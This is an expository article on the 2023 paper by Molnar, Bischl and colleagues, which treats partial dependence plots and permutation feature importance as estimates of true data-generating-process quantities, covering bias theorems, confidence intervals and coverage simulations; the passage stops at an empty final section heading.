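# Relating Partial Dependence Plots and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data-Generating Process: The 2023 Paper by Molnar, Bischl and Colleagues

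## What the two methods compute and what they leave unsaid

Partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance are two common methods for describing a trained machine-learning model. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input, or feature, varies. Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much the model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values. Both methods need only predictions from the model, so they work on a neural network as well as on a decision tree. Jerome Friedman introduced the plot. Leo Breiman introduced the importance score in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici gave a version for any model in 2019.

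Scientists now use both methods to learn about fish stocks, reservoirs and diseases, but the results lack two things that a linear regression provides. Each regression coefficient comes with a standard error and, if the regression's assumptions hold, estimates a definite quantity in the population. A random forest has many split points and no such coefficients. An analyst can draw its PDP or rank its features, but the curve comes without an error band, and there is no agreed quantity outside the model to check it against.

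Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary researcher who has a public heart-disease dataset of 918 records. She compares three kinds of model by Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Logistic regression scores 0.130, a single decision tree 0.258 and a random forest 0.125, so she chooses the forest. Its margin over logistic regression is thin, and by choosing it she gives up coefficients with standard errors. Her three most important features are the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram, the type of chest pain and cholesterol. Her PDP for age rises, with a small bump around 55. These results look plausible to her, but she cannot tell whether the bump reflects heart disease itself, this particular forest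 or the rows she averaged over.

### The paper and its two versions

The paper treats PDP and PFI as statistical estimates of true quantities and puts confidence intervals around them. Eight people wrote it, six of them at LMU Munich. The first three listed, Christoph Molnar, Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König, contributed equally.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) released a first version with six authors under the same title on 3 September 2021. It became a chapter of Molnar's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022), which Bernd Bischl supervised. According to the thesis, Molnar wrote most of the text, Freiesleben and König developed some of the proofs, and Marvin Wright helped with the simulations. Julia Herbinger and Tim Reisinger joined for the longer version, which Molnar and colleagues published at the first World Conference on eXplainable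 Artificial Intelligence in Lisbon in July 2023.

The later version differs in substance too. The 2021 version defined partial dependence with one way of averaging over the other features and mentioned alternatives only in remarks. The 2023 version makes the choice of averaging method part of both definitions and adds a comparison with intervals that certain probabilistic models produce on their own.

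### Terms

The data-generating process (DGP) is the unknown mechanism that produces the data, written as a joint probability distribution of the features $X$ and the target $Y$. This distribution determines the true function $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average target among all cases with features $x$. No prediction rule has a lower expected squared error than $f$. When the target is yes or no, coded 1 and 0, $f(x)$ is the probability of a yes.

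A learner is a training procedure, such as random forests with fixed settings. A model, written $\hat f$, is the single function that the learner returns for one dataset. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, reserve the word "model" for this fitted function because scientists use it for many things. The distinction matters because the training data are a random sample, and a new sample would yield a different model. Molnar and colleagues gave the example of a decision tree that never splits on some feature. The feature's importance is exactly zero in that tree, but a tree grown on a slightly different sample might well split on it.

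The last term is the loss $L(y, \hat y)$, the penalty for predicting $\hat y$ when the true value is $y$. Squared error, $(y - \hat y)^2$, is the usual choice for numerical targets.

### The two formulas

Call the feature of interest $X_S$ and all the remaining features $X_C$. The partial dependence of a model at the value $x$ is

$$PD(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat f(x, \tilde X_C)\right], \qquad \tilde X_C \sim \varphi(x).$$

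The analyst fixes the feature of interest at $x$, fills in the other features with values $\tilde X_C$, and averages the predictions. The symbol $\varphi$ stands for the sampler, the rule for drawing the filled-in values. In practice nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the analyst draws $r$ sets of values and takes their mean:

$$\widehat{PD}(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \hat f\left(x, \tilde x_C^{(i)}\right).$$

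Doing this at a grid of values of $x$ and joining the points gives the plot.

Permutation feature importance is a difference between two expected losses:

$$PFI = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_S, X_C)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, \hat f(X)\right)\right].$$

The second term is the model's ordinary error. In the first, the other features and the target keep their real values while a drawn value $\tilde X_S$ takes the place of the feature of interest. (For PD the sampler fills in everything except the feature of interest; for PFI it fills in only that feature.) The estimate averages over $n_2$ rows of evaluation data, with $r$ replacement draws for each row:

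$$\widehat{PFI} = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} L\left(y^{(i)}, \hat f(\tilde x_S^{(k,i)}, x_C^{(i)})\right) - L\left(y^{(i)}, \hat f(x^{(i)})\right)\right).$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ and $x^{(i)}$ are the target and features of row $i$, and $\tilde x_S^{(k,i)}$ is the $k$-th replacement for that row. The evaluation rows must not have been used to train the learner, or the loss estimates will be biased. The loss must also be computable row by row, which rules out summary measures such as the area under the ROC curve.

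### Three rows by hand

For example, the model $\hat f = 2x_1 + x_2$ predicts 0, 3 and 6 on a dataset of three rows, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. If the targets are also 0, 3 and 6, the model starts with zero error.

We can compute the partial dependence at $x_1 = 0$ by pairing $x_1 = 0$ with every value of $x_2$ in the data. The predictions are 0, 1 and 2, and their average is 1. We can also use only the values of $x_2$ that occur together with $x_1 = 0$. The only such value is $x_2 = 0$, so the result is 0.

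The marginal sampler draws the filled-in values without regard to the feature of interest, while the conditional sampler draws them from their distribution given that feature. Over the whole grid, the marginal curve runs through 1, 3 and 5, rising by 2 per step, which is the coefficient of $x_1$ in the model. The conditional curve runs through 0, 3 and 6, rising by 3 per step because $x_2$ always increases with $x_1$ in these data. Both curves are correct, but the marginal curve shows how the model responds to $x_1$ alone, and the conditional curve shows what the model predicts on average for cases with a given $x_1$.

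For the importance of $x_1$, shift its column from 0, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 0 and leave everything else in place.

| Original row | Target | Row after the shift | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 |

Shuffling the column raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8, so the estimated importance is 8. A different shuffle could give a different number. The average increase over all six possible orderings of the column is 16/3, or about 5.3. The difference between 8 and 5.3 is Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a few random draws instead of the full average and occurs even though the model stays the same.

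With the conditional sampler, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have zero importance. Given $x_2$, $x_1$ can take only the value it already has, so replacing it changes nothing, and the same holds for $x_2$ given $x_1$. The two features together determine the target completely, so the zero scores don't mean that neither feature matters. Conditional importance measures what a feature adds when all the others are already known, and two features that duplicate each other add nothing. The heart-disease researcher uses this version, and many of her importance values are small for the same reason.

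### Extrapolation

None of the shifted rows in the table occurs in the data, and $(0,2)$ lies farthest from the line $x_1 = x_2$, which contains every observed row. The data provide no evidence for the model's prediction of 2 at that point. The models $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ also fit the three rows perfectly, but they predict 0 and 6 at $(0,2)$. The same shift gives $x_1$ an importance of 18 under $3x_1$ and zero under $3x_2$. The marginal score thus depends heavily on which model the learner happened to return, even though which one is right cannot be determined from the data.

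This is the extrapolation problem, the central criticism in Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019). They simulated 2,000 observations of a target that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a coefficient of 1, so their true importance was equal, and the ninth had a coefficient of 1.2. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the ninth as well. For linear regressions, the ranking stayed correct. With independent features, all three learners agreed. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible learner, a common combination in applied machine learning.

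A smaller simulation showed how an irrelevant feature can appear important. It had 200 points and two correlated features, and only $x_1$ influenced the target. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ where there were data, but on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree predicts the average target of the training rows that share a leaf with the new point, and a leaf that covers an empty corner contains only rows from one end of the data cloud or the other. Shuffling the irrelevant feature moves many rows into those corners, so the predictions change sharply and the feature appears important.

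Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, carried the argument further and recommended measuring how much performance changes when the analyst mutes a feature's effect. Molnar agrees that permutation forces extrapolation but does not call marginal plots wrong. They describe how the prediction function behaves at unlikely points, which someone auditing a model may want to know but which is much less useful to a scientist who wants to learn about patients.

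Conditional sampling solves the problem if the sampler is perfect, because the filled-in rows then follow the same distribution as the real ones. But real samplers are estimates. The heart-disease researcher draws continuous features by predicting each one from the others and adding a randomly chosen residual, the part that the prediction missed. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) tried essentially this method in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* on two features with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points still fell outside the possible range. They instead convert each feature to a normal scale first, shuffle the residuals there, and convert back. They prove that the new rows then have the right distribution, provided that a Gaussian copula (the dependence pattern of a multivariate normal distribution) describes how the features depend on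 each other. Many datasets will violate that assumption. Cynthia Rudin, who helped extend permutation importance to all models in 2019, co-wrote the paper.

### Uncertainty before 2023

Several groups had already worked out standard errors or intervals for importance scores, but only for random forests. Altmann and colleagues had a test of whether a forest's importance score differs from what chance would produce. The methods of Watson and Wright and of Williamson and colleagues are closer to the 2023 paper because they work for any model. Unlike them, Molnar and colleagues correct the variance estimate, which is too small when refitted models share data, and relate the score to a true PFI.

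Some models, such as Bayesian additive regression trees and Gaussian processes, produce a distribution over predictions, which can be used to draw uncertainty bands around a partial dependence curve. Cafri and Bailey did this for Bayesian additive regression trees, and Moosbauer and colleagues did it for Gaussian processes. The approach does not work for an ordinary random forest, which does not produce such a distribution. Applied researchers had also drawn bands in studies of volunteer labour, air quality and weather forecasts for wildfires, among others. According to Molnar and colleagues, their bands either covered only Monte Carlo error or included variation between models without correcting for shared data, so they are likely to be too narrow.

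Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took a different approach, using Rashomon sets, which contain all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. They report the range of a feature's importance across the set. In the three-row example, $3x_1$, $3x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2$ all belong to the set, and the range for $x_1$ under the shift used above would include everything from 0 to 18. This range shows how little the data constrain the feature's importance. It is not a confidence interval, because it covers every sufficiently accurate model, including any that the scientist's own learner would never produce.

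Better error bars would not have answered the researcher's question, because a confidence interval requires an estimand, the true quantity that the estimate is supposed to recover. Molnar and colleagues point out that PD and PFI had no estimand in the DGP. Hooker and Mentch had nearly defined one when they worked out what the methods return for a known response function, but they used the result as a benchmark for simulations. Molnar and colleagues apply the same two formulas to the true function $f$ and make the result the target of estimation.

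## The true quantities and when the estimates are unbiased

Molnar and colleagues call the partial dependence of the true function $f$ the DGP-PD and its permutation feature importance the DGP-PFI:

$$\text{DGP-PD}(x) = PD_f(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x, \tilde X_C)\right],$$

$$\text{DGP-PFI} = PFI_f = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde X_S, X_C)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right].$$

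The true PD and PFI don't depend on a learner or a training sample. They can't be computed in a real application, because the true function $f$ is unknown. In a simulation, however, the researcher chooses $f$ and can check how far a trained model's PD and PFI are from the true values. Defining these estimands also makes it meaningful to ask whether an estimate is biased.

With squared error the DGP-PFI takes a simpler form. The only error $f$ makes is noise, the part of the target that the features do not determine. This noise adds the same amount to both losses and cancels, which leaves

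$$\text{DGP-PFI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X) - f(\tilde X_S, X_C)\right)^2\right],$$

the average squared change in $f$ when a drawn value replaces the real one. A noisier target therefore does not lower a feature's true importance.

The sampler is part of both definitions, so each true quantity has a marginal and a conditional version for a given feature, and the two can differ substantially. For example (this example is not from the paper), let $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. Under the marginal sampler, $x_2$ averages zero whatever the value of $x_1$, so the DGP-PD of $x_1$ is a line with slope 2. Under the conditional sampler, $x_2$ averages $0.8x_1$ for a given $x_1$, so the slope is 2.8.

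Replacing $x_1$ changes $f$ by twice the difference between the old and new values, so the DGP-PFI is four times the mean squared difference. Two independent draws of $x_1$ have a mean squared difference of 2, so the marginal DGP-PFI is 8. Given $x_2$, the variance of $x_1$ falls to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. This reduces the mean squared difference to 0.72 and gives a conditional DGP-PFI of 2.88.

### Where the true function has no value

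Because $f(x)$ is an average over cases with features $x$, it has no value where no such case can occur. The marginal sampler can produce such points. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms. In a population that includes newborns, the marginal DGP-PD of height at 2 metres would have to include that person's risk of disease, which is undefined. A random forest will still return a number for that person, so the model's marginal curve exists even though the true curve it should estimate does not. The same holds for the three-row example if $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the population.

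Correlation alone does not make the marginal quantities undefined. Two normal features with a correlation of 0.8 can in principle take any pair of values, so the marginal quantities in the illustration exist, although some pairs are so rare that a learner will have no data near them. The conditional quantities do not have this problem. Molnar and colleagues still allow the marginal sampler because under certain conditions it recovers causal effects or the coefficients of a linear process, such as the slope of 2 in the illustration.

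### From the true curve to the plotted one

Three errors lie between the DGP-PD and the curve that an analyst plots:

$$PD_f \;\xrightarrow{\text{learner bias}}\; \mathbb{E}_F\left[PD_{\hat f}\right] \;\xrightarrow{\text{learner variance}}\; PD_{\hat f} \;\xrightarrow{\text{Monte Carlo error}}\; \widehat{PD}_{\hat f}.$$

The subscript $F$ means averaging over the models that the learner would return for different training samples. The average curve is the learner-PD, which can differ from the true curve because of learner bias. The analyst usually has only one model, and its curve, the model-PD, differs from the average because of learner variance. Estimating the model-PD from a finite number of rows adds Monte Carlo error. PFI estimates have the same three sources of error.

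For the part of the chain that ends at the model-PD, the mean squared error splits in the usual way:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[\left(PD_f(x) - PD_{\hat f}(x)\right)^2\right] = \underbrace{\left(PD_f(x) - \mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_F\left[PD_{\hat f}(x)\right]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The same formula holds for PFI. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to the plotted estimate for the marginal sampler. With $n$ rows held out of training, Monte Carlo error adds a third term, $\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}_F\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x, X_C))\right]$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

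To quantify these errors, suppose the learner in the illustration returns fit A or fit B with equal probability. The average of the two models is $2x_1 + x_2$, so the learner is unbiased. The table gives the results for $x_1$.

| Function | PD slope, marginal | PD slope, conditional | PFI, marginal | PFI, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function, $2x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.88 |
| Fit A, $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.16 |
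| Fit B, $2.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 2.5 | 2.9 | 12 | 3.60 |
| Average of the two fits | 2 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 2.88 |

At $x_1 = 1$ the true marginal curve has height 2, and the fits give 1.5 and 2.5. The bias is zero and the learner variance is 0.25. With 100 held-out rows, Monte Carlo error adds an average variance of 0.0125, a twentieth of the learner variance. A million more held-out rows would remove almost all of the Monte Carlo error, but either fit's estimate would still be off by about 0.5.

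The conditional curve varies much less between fits. Its two heights at $x_1 = 1$ are 2.7 and 2.9, which gives a learner variance of 0.01. The fits divide the effect between the two correlated features differently, but their predictions differ far less for the cases that occur, and the conditional curve averages over only those cases.

### Theorem 1: partial dependence

Theorem 1 covers the first step of the chain. If the learner is unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)] = f(x)$ at every $x$, then PD is unbiased too. The proof swaps the order of two averages:

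$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[PD_{\hat f}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_F\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde X_C}\left[\hat f(x, \tilde X_C)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde X_C}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\hat f(x, \tilde X_C)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde X_C}\left[f(x, \tilde X_C)\right] = PD_f(x).$$

The average of many models' curves equals the curve of the average model, and the average model is $f$. Fubini's theorem allows this change in the order of averaging as long as the predictions are not too extreme. König (2023) reprints the full proof in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, and bounded predictions are enough for it to hold. Any model that predicts probabilities meets this condition.

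The swap works for either sampler, and the slopes in the table average to 2 and 2.8. But the assumption behind it is harder to meet with the marginal sampler, because the learner must then be right on average even at combinations of features it has hardly ever seen. In their 2021 version, Molnar and colleagues call this "critical or even unreasonable" outside the data distribution, where there are no observations to correct the model. Even within the data distribution, a learner can be biased because its model class is too simple, the sample is small, or the analyst regularises it, accepting some bias to reduce variance.

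An unbiased learner is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased marginal curve. Heiß and colleagues show that the curve's bias at $x$ equals the learner's bias averaged over the other features, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal features, and let the learner be a linear regression without an interaction term. Its average model is $x_1$, which is wrong almost everywhere. But the DGP-PD of $x_1$ is also $x_1$, because $x_2$ has mean zero, so the regression gets the curve right on average.

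### Theorem 2: importance and the conditional sampler

The same argument fails for PFI because squared error involves the square of the prediction, and the average of a square is not the square of the average. Theorem 2 therefore needs more assumptions. If the loss is squared error, the learner is unbiased and the sampler is conditional, then the PFI of the fitted models equals the DGP-PFI on average.

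The reason lies in the two losses that PFI compares. Averaged over training samples, each of them is a sum of noise, a squared-bias term and the learner variance. The noise cancels in the subtraction. For an unbiased learner, the squared-bias term is zero on the real rows. On the altered rows, the average model returns $f(\tilde X_S, X_C)$ while the target still follows $f(X)$, and the mean squared gap between the two is precisely the DGP-PFI. Only the variances remain:

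$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[PFI_{\hat f}\right] - PFI_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_F\left(\hat f(\tilde X_S, X_C)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_F\left(\hat f(X)\right)\right].$$

Molnar and colleagues call this difference variance inflation. It measures how much more predictions vary from one fitted model to another on altered rows than on real ones. Under the conditional sampler, the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real rows, so the difference is zero. Under the marginal sampler, it is zero if the feature is independent of all the others, but generally nonzero if it is not. Molnar and colleagues stated this as a corollary in 2021 but left it out of the 2023 text.

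The two fits show the effect because they miss $f$ by $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$ in opposite directions, so their variance at any point is $0.25(x_1 - x_2)^2$. On real rows the variance averages only 0.1, because correlated features tend to have similar values. Shuffling breaks the link between the features and raises the average to 0.5. This increase of 0.4 is the whole gap between the true marginal importance of 8 and the fits' average of 8.4. Refitting the model many more times would not remove the gap, because the average over refits would settle at 8.4.

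A learner's predictions usually vary more from fit to fit where data are sparse, so variance inflation tends to make correlated features look too important under the marginal sampler. Hooker and Mentch found that importance was overstated in this way with forests and neural networks, although bias in the empty regions may also have contributed.

### Theorem 3: the error of a single model

Theorem 2 concerns an average over many models, and the scientist often has one. Theorem 3 gives the exact gap between its conditional PFI and the truth, again for squared error:

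$$PFI_f - PFI_{\hat f} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_C) - \mathrm{Cov}(f, \hat f \mid X_C)\right].$$

The variance and covariance describe how $f$ and $\hat f$ vary with the feature of interest while the other features stay fixed. The result follows from a short calculation. Write $\hat f$ for the prediction on a real row and $\tilde f$ for the same model's prediction on the altered row. Expanding the squares in the definition of PFI gives

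$$PFI_{\hat f} = \mathbb{E}[\tilde f^2] - \mathbb{E}[\hat f^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\hat f] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\tilde f].$$

The first two terms cancel because real and altered rows have the same distribution. Now hold $X_C$ fixed. The average of $Y\hat f$ equals the average of $f\hat f$, since $f$ is the mean of $Y$ given the features. The replacement value carries no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_C$ already provides, so the average of $Y\tilde f$ is the average of $f$ times the average of $\hat f$. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance, and therefore

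$$PFI_{\hat f} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(f, \hat f \mid X_C)\right].$$

When $\hat f = f$, the covariance becomes a variance, so $PFI_f = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_C)]$. The theorem follows from taking the difference between this and the expression for $\hat f$.

Theorem 2 also follows from the covariance formula in one step. Covariance is linear in $\hat f$, so averaging over an unbiased learner's models replaces $\hat f$ with $f$. Unlike the published proof, this one does not require the noise to have the same variance everywhere. It therefore covers yes-or-no targets such as heart disease when the analyst measures importance with the Brier score, which is a squared error.

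In the illustration, a linear model with coefficient $b$ on $x_1$ has a conditional PFI of $2 \times 2 \times b \times 0.36 = 1.44b$, which is 2.16 for fit A, 3.60 for fit B and 2.88 for the truth. Importance is proportional to the coefficient, so a regularised regression that shrinks $b$ to 10% below its true value also understates the importance by 10%. A coefficient with the wrong sign makes the importance negative.

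Theorem 3 shows that a model can overstate conditional importance, contrary to the intuition, mentioned by Molnar and colleagues, that it can only understate it because it cannot use more information about the target than the data-generating process contains. A model overstates importance when its covariance with $f$ exceeds the variance of $f$ on average. This requires its predictions to respond to the feature more strongly than $f$ does, and largely in the same direction. Fit B overstates importance because its coefficient of 2.5 is too steep. Accuracy does not reveal whether a model overstates or understates importance. Both fits have a mean squared error exactly 0.1 above the noise, yet fit A understates the importance of $x_1$ by a quarter and fit B overstates it by a quarter.

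A missed interaction has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, the true importance of $x_1$ is 4. The linear regression has an average slope of 1 in $x_1$ but leaves out how that slope depends on $x_2$. This biased learner therefore gets the PDP right, but its importance for $x_1$ averages 2, half the true value.

Irrelevant features are an easier case. If $f$ does not change with a feature once the others are known, its covariance with any model is zero. Every model, however biased, then gives the feature a conditional importance of exactly zero if the sampler is perfect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, extend this to estimated samplers. Under conditions on the loss and the model, the estimated importance of an irrelevant feature tends to zero if either the sampler approaches the true conditional distribution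 or the model comes to ignore the feature as the data grow. They call this property double robustness. It applies only to irrelevant features, so it helps a scientist decide whether a feature matters but not estimate how much.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues relate conditional importance to the Total Sobol Index, the amount by which the lowest achievable error rises when a feature is unavailable. For squared error, this index is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_C)]$, exactly half the conditional DGP-PFI. The conditional DGP-PFI is twice as large because PFI removes the real value and also gives the model a random wrong one. In the illustration, if a scientist stopped measuring $x_1$ and made the best possible use of $x_2$, her squared error would rise by 1.44, half the conditional DGP-PFI of 2.88.

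## How the confidence intervals are built and how well they work

Molnar and colleagues give two confidence intervals that measure how much an analyst's estimate varies. The model-level interval treats one fitted model as fixed and includes only Monte Carlo error. The learner-level interval requires refitting the model and also includes learner variance. Neither interval includes learner bias, because an analyst with one dataset cannot observe the true function.

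### An interval for one fixed model

To estimate partial dependence at a value $x$, the analyst averages $r$ predictions. The variance of that average follows from the spread of the predictions around it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\left[\widehat{PD}(x)\right] = \frac{1}{r(r-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\left(\hat f(x, \tilde x_C^{(i)}) - \widehat{PD}(x)\right)^2.$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus $t$ times the square root of this variance, where $t$ is the 97.5% quantile of the t-distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom (1.98 for 100 predictions). Repeating the calculation along the grid gives a band around the curve. The band is pointwise, so the 95% applies to each value of $x$ separately, not to the whole curve.

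For PFI the analyst does the same with the increase in loss on each of the $n_2$ evaluation rows, using $n_2 - 1$ degrees of freedom. In the three-row example the increases were 4, 4 and 16, with a mean of 8. Their standard error is 4 and the t-quantile for two degrees of freedom is 4.30, so the interval is 8 ± 17.2. This interval includes zero, so three rows are too few to show that the importance is positive.

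More held-out rows make the interval narrower, but it narrows around the model's own value rather than the true value. Fit A in the earlier illustration has a marginal curve that is 0.5 too low at $x_1 = 1$. The interval extends about 0.30 to either side of the estimate with 100 held-out rows, and about 0.03 with 10,000. It will usually miss the true value with 100 rows and almost always with 10,000. In the 2021 version of the paper, Molnar and colleagues recommend the model-level interval when the fixed model is itself the subject, as in an audit.

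### An interval for the learner

The learner-level interval takes four steps:

1. Draw a training set from the $n$ available rows and set the remaining rows aside for testing.
2. Train the learner, then compute the PD or PFI of the resulting model on the test rows.
3. Repeat this $m$ times with new random splits.
4. Average the $m$ estimates and compute their sample variance $S^2$.

Writing $\hat\theta_d$ for the estimate from refit $d$ and $\bar\theta$ for the average, the estimated variance of the average is

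$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\left[\bar\theta\right] = \left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right) S^2, \qquad S^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\left(\hat\theta_d - \bar\theta\right)^2.$$

The interval is again the average plus or minus $t$ times the square root of the variance, but $t$ now has $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Because each refit has its own training and test rows, $S^2$ includes both learner variance and Monte Carlo error.

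The training sets can be drawn by subsampling or bootstrapping. Subsampling draws a fixed share of the rows without replacement (63.2% in the paper's simulations). Bootstrapping draws $n$ rows with replacement, so each sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct rows on average.

The constant $c$ depends on how the data for each refit are obtained. If every refit used entirely new data, $c$ would be zero and the formula would be the usual one for the variance of a mean. This is possible in a simulation, but a scientist usually has one dataset and must reuse its rows.

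### Why shared data call for a correction

If a heart-disease dataset happens to contain unusually many young patients who are ill, most refits will overstate the risk at young ages. The spread of the refits does not reflect this shared error, so an interval with $c = 0$ is too narrow.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the size of this effect for estimates of prediction error. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

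$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\bar\theta\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[S^2\right] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which the analyst should multiply $S^2$. It is $1/m + \rho/(1-\rho)$, so the right value of $c$ is $\rho/(1-\rho)$.

The difficulty is that $\rho$ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with what they call a "naive surrogate". They assume that the loss on a test row depends on that row and on the number of training rows, but not on which rows the learner trained on. Two estimates are then correlated only because their test sets overlap. With $n_1$ training rows and $n_2$ test rows, the correlation is $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which gives

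$$c = \frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

Molnar and colleagues use this value for PD and PFI but warn that the simplification behind it is strong and usually false. An exact replacement may not exist. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no variance estimator is unbiased under every distribution for k-fold cross-validation, a related scheme that uses each row as test data exactly once.

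The correction can make the interval about three times as wide. Suppose the estimates from 15 refits have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each refit uses 63.2% of the rows for training and 36.8% for testing. The t-quantile is then 2.14 and $c$ is 0.58. The interval is ±0.055 without the correction and ±0.173 with it. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 0.10 and changes the number of refits.

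| Refits | Half-width with $c = 0$ | Half-width with $c = n_2/n_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.246 |
| 15 | 0.055 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.153 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.150 |

The uncorrected interval shrinks towards zero, so an analyst could get any level of precision by running the computer for longer, without collecting more data. The corrected interval levels off at about 0.150.

### Coverage in simulations

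Molnar and colleagues tested the learner-level intervals on two data-generating processes. One is linear, $y = x_1 - x_2 + \varepsilon$. The other is non-linear, $y = x_1 - \sqrt{1-x_2} + x_3x_4 + (x_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon$. All features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. They trained linear models, regression trees and random forests on datasets of 100 and 1,000 rows, refitted each learner 15 times, and repeated every experiment 10,000 times. For comparison, they ran a version in which every refit used new data.

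Coverage is the share of experiments in which the interval contained its target. The table shows some of the results for 1,000 rows.

| Learner and data | Quantity | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear data | PD | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Linear model, linear data | PFI | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
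| Forest, non-linear data | PD | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Forest, non-linear data | PFI | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Tree, non-linear data | PFI | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With new data, the intervals work as they should. With shared data and no correction, they fail badly, and coverage is at most 0.68 for every combination of learner, dataset and sampling scheme. The correction improves coverage in every case, but it still ranges from 0.59 to 0.99. Larger datasets do not solve the problem. For the linear model on non-linear data, coverage of the corrected bootstrap interval for PFI falls from 0.81 with 100 rows to 0.67 with 1,000.

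The target in all these experiments is the learner's average, which Molnar and colleagues computed from 10,000 separate runs, rather than the DGP-PD or DGP-PFI. This distinction matters for the linear model on non-linear data. Its PD intervals reach 0.95 coverage with new data, although a straight line cannot follow the term $-\sqrt{1-x_2}$. At $x_2 = 1$, the true curve lies 0.27 above the best-fitting line. The intervals usually contain the average line, but with enough data they would almost always exclude the true curve at that point.

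### Where the correction falls short

The simplest learner has the worst coverage on the simplest data, probably because of the assumption that the choice of training rows does not matter. This assumption is tolerable for prediction error, which varies largely because the test rows vary. But the PD of a linear model depends mainly on its coefficients, which are estimated from the training rows.

If each estimate is simply an average over the training rows, two estimates have a correlation equal to the training share, 0.632, instead of the test share, 0.368. The right value of $c$ is then 1.72, about three times the value the analyst uses. For the linear simulation with subsampling and 1,000 rows, a rough calculation puts the correlation between PD estimates at about 0.61. This implies coverage of 0.33 without the correction and 0.80 with it, the same figures that Molnar and colleagues found.

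For the PFI of a linear model, the correlation is probably even higher, because an unusual row can push the estimate in the same direction whether it is in the training set or the test set. Trees change so much from one training set to the next that their estimates are less correlated, and the correction is sometimes larger than needed. Bootstrap samples also differ from one another more than subsamples do, which helps to explain why bootstrapping gives better coverage.

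### Comparison with bands from probabilistic models

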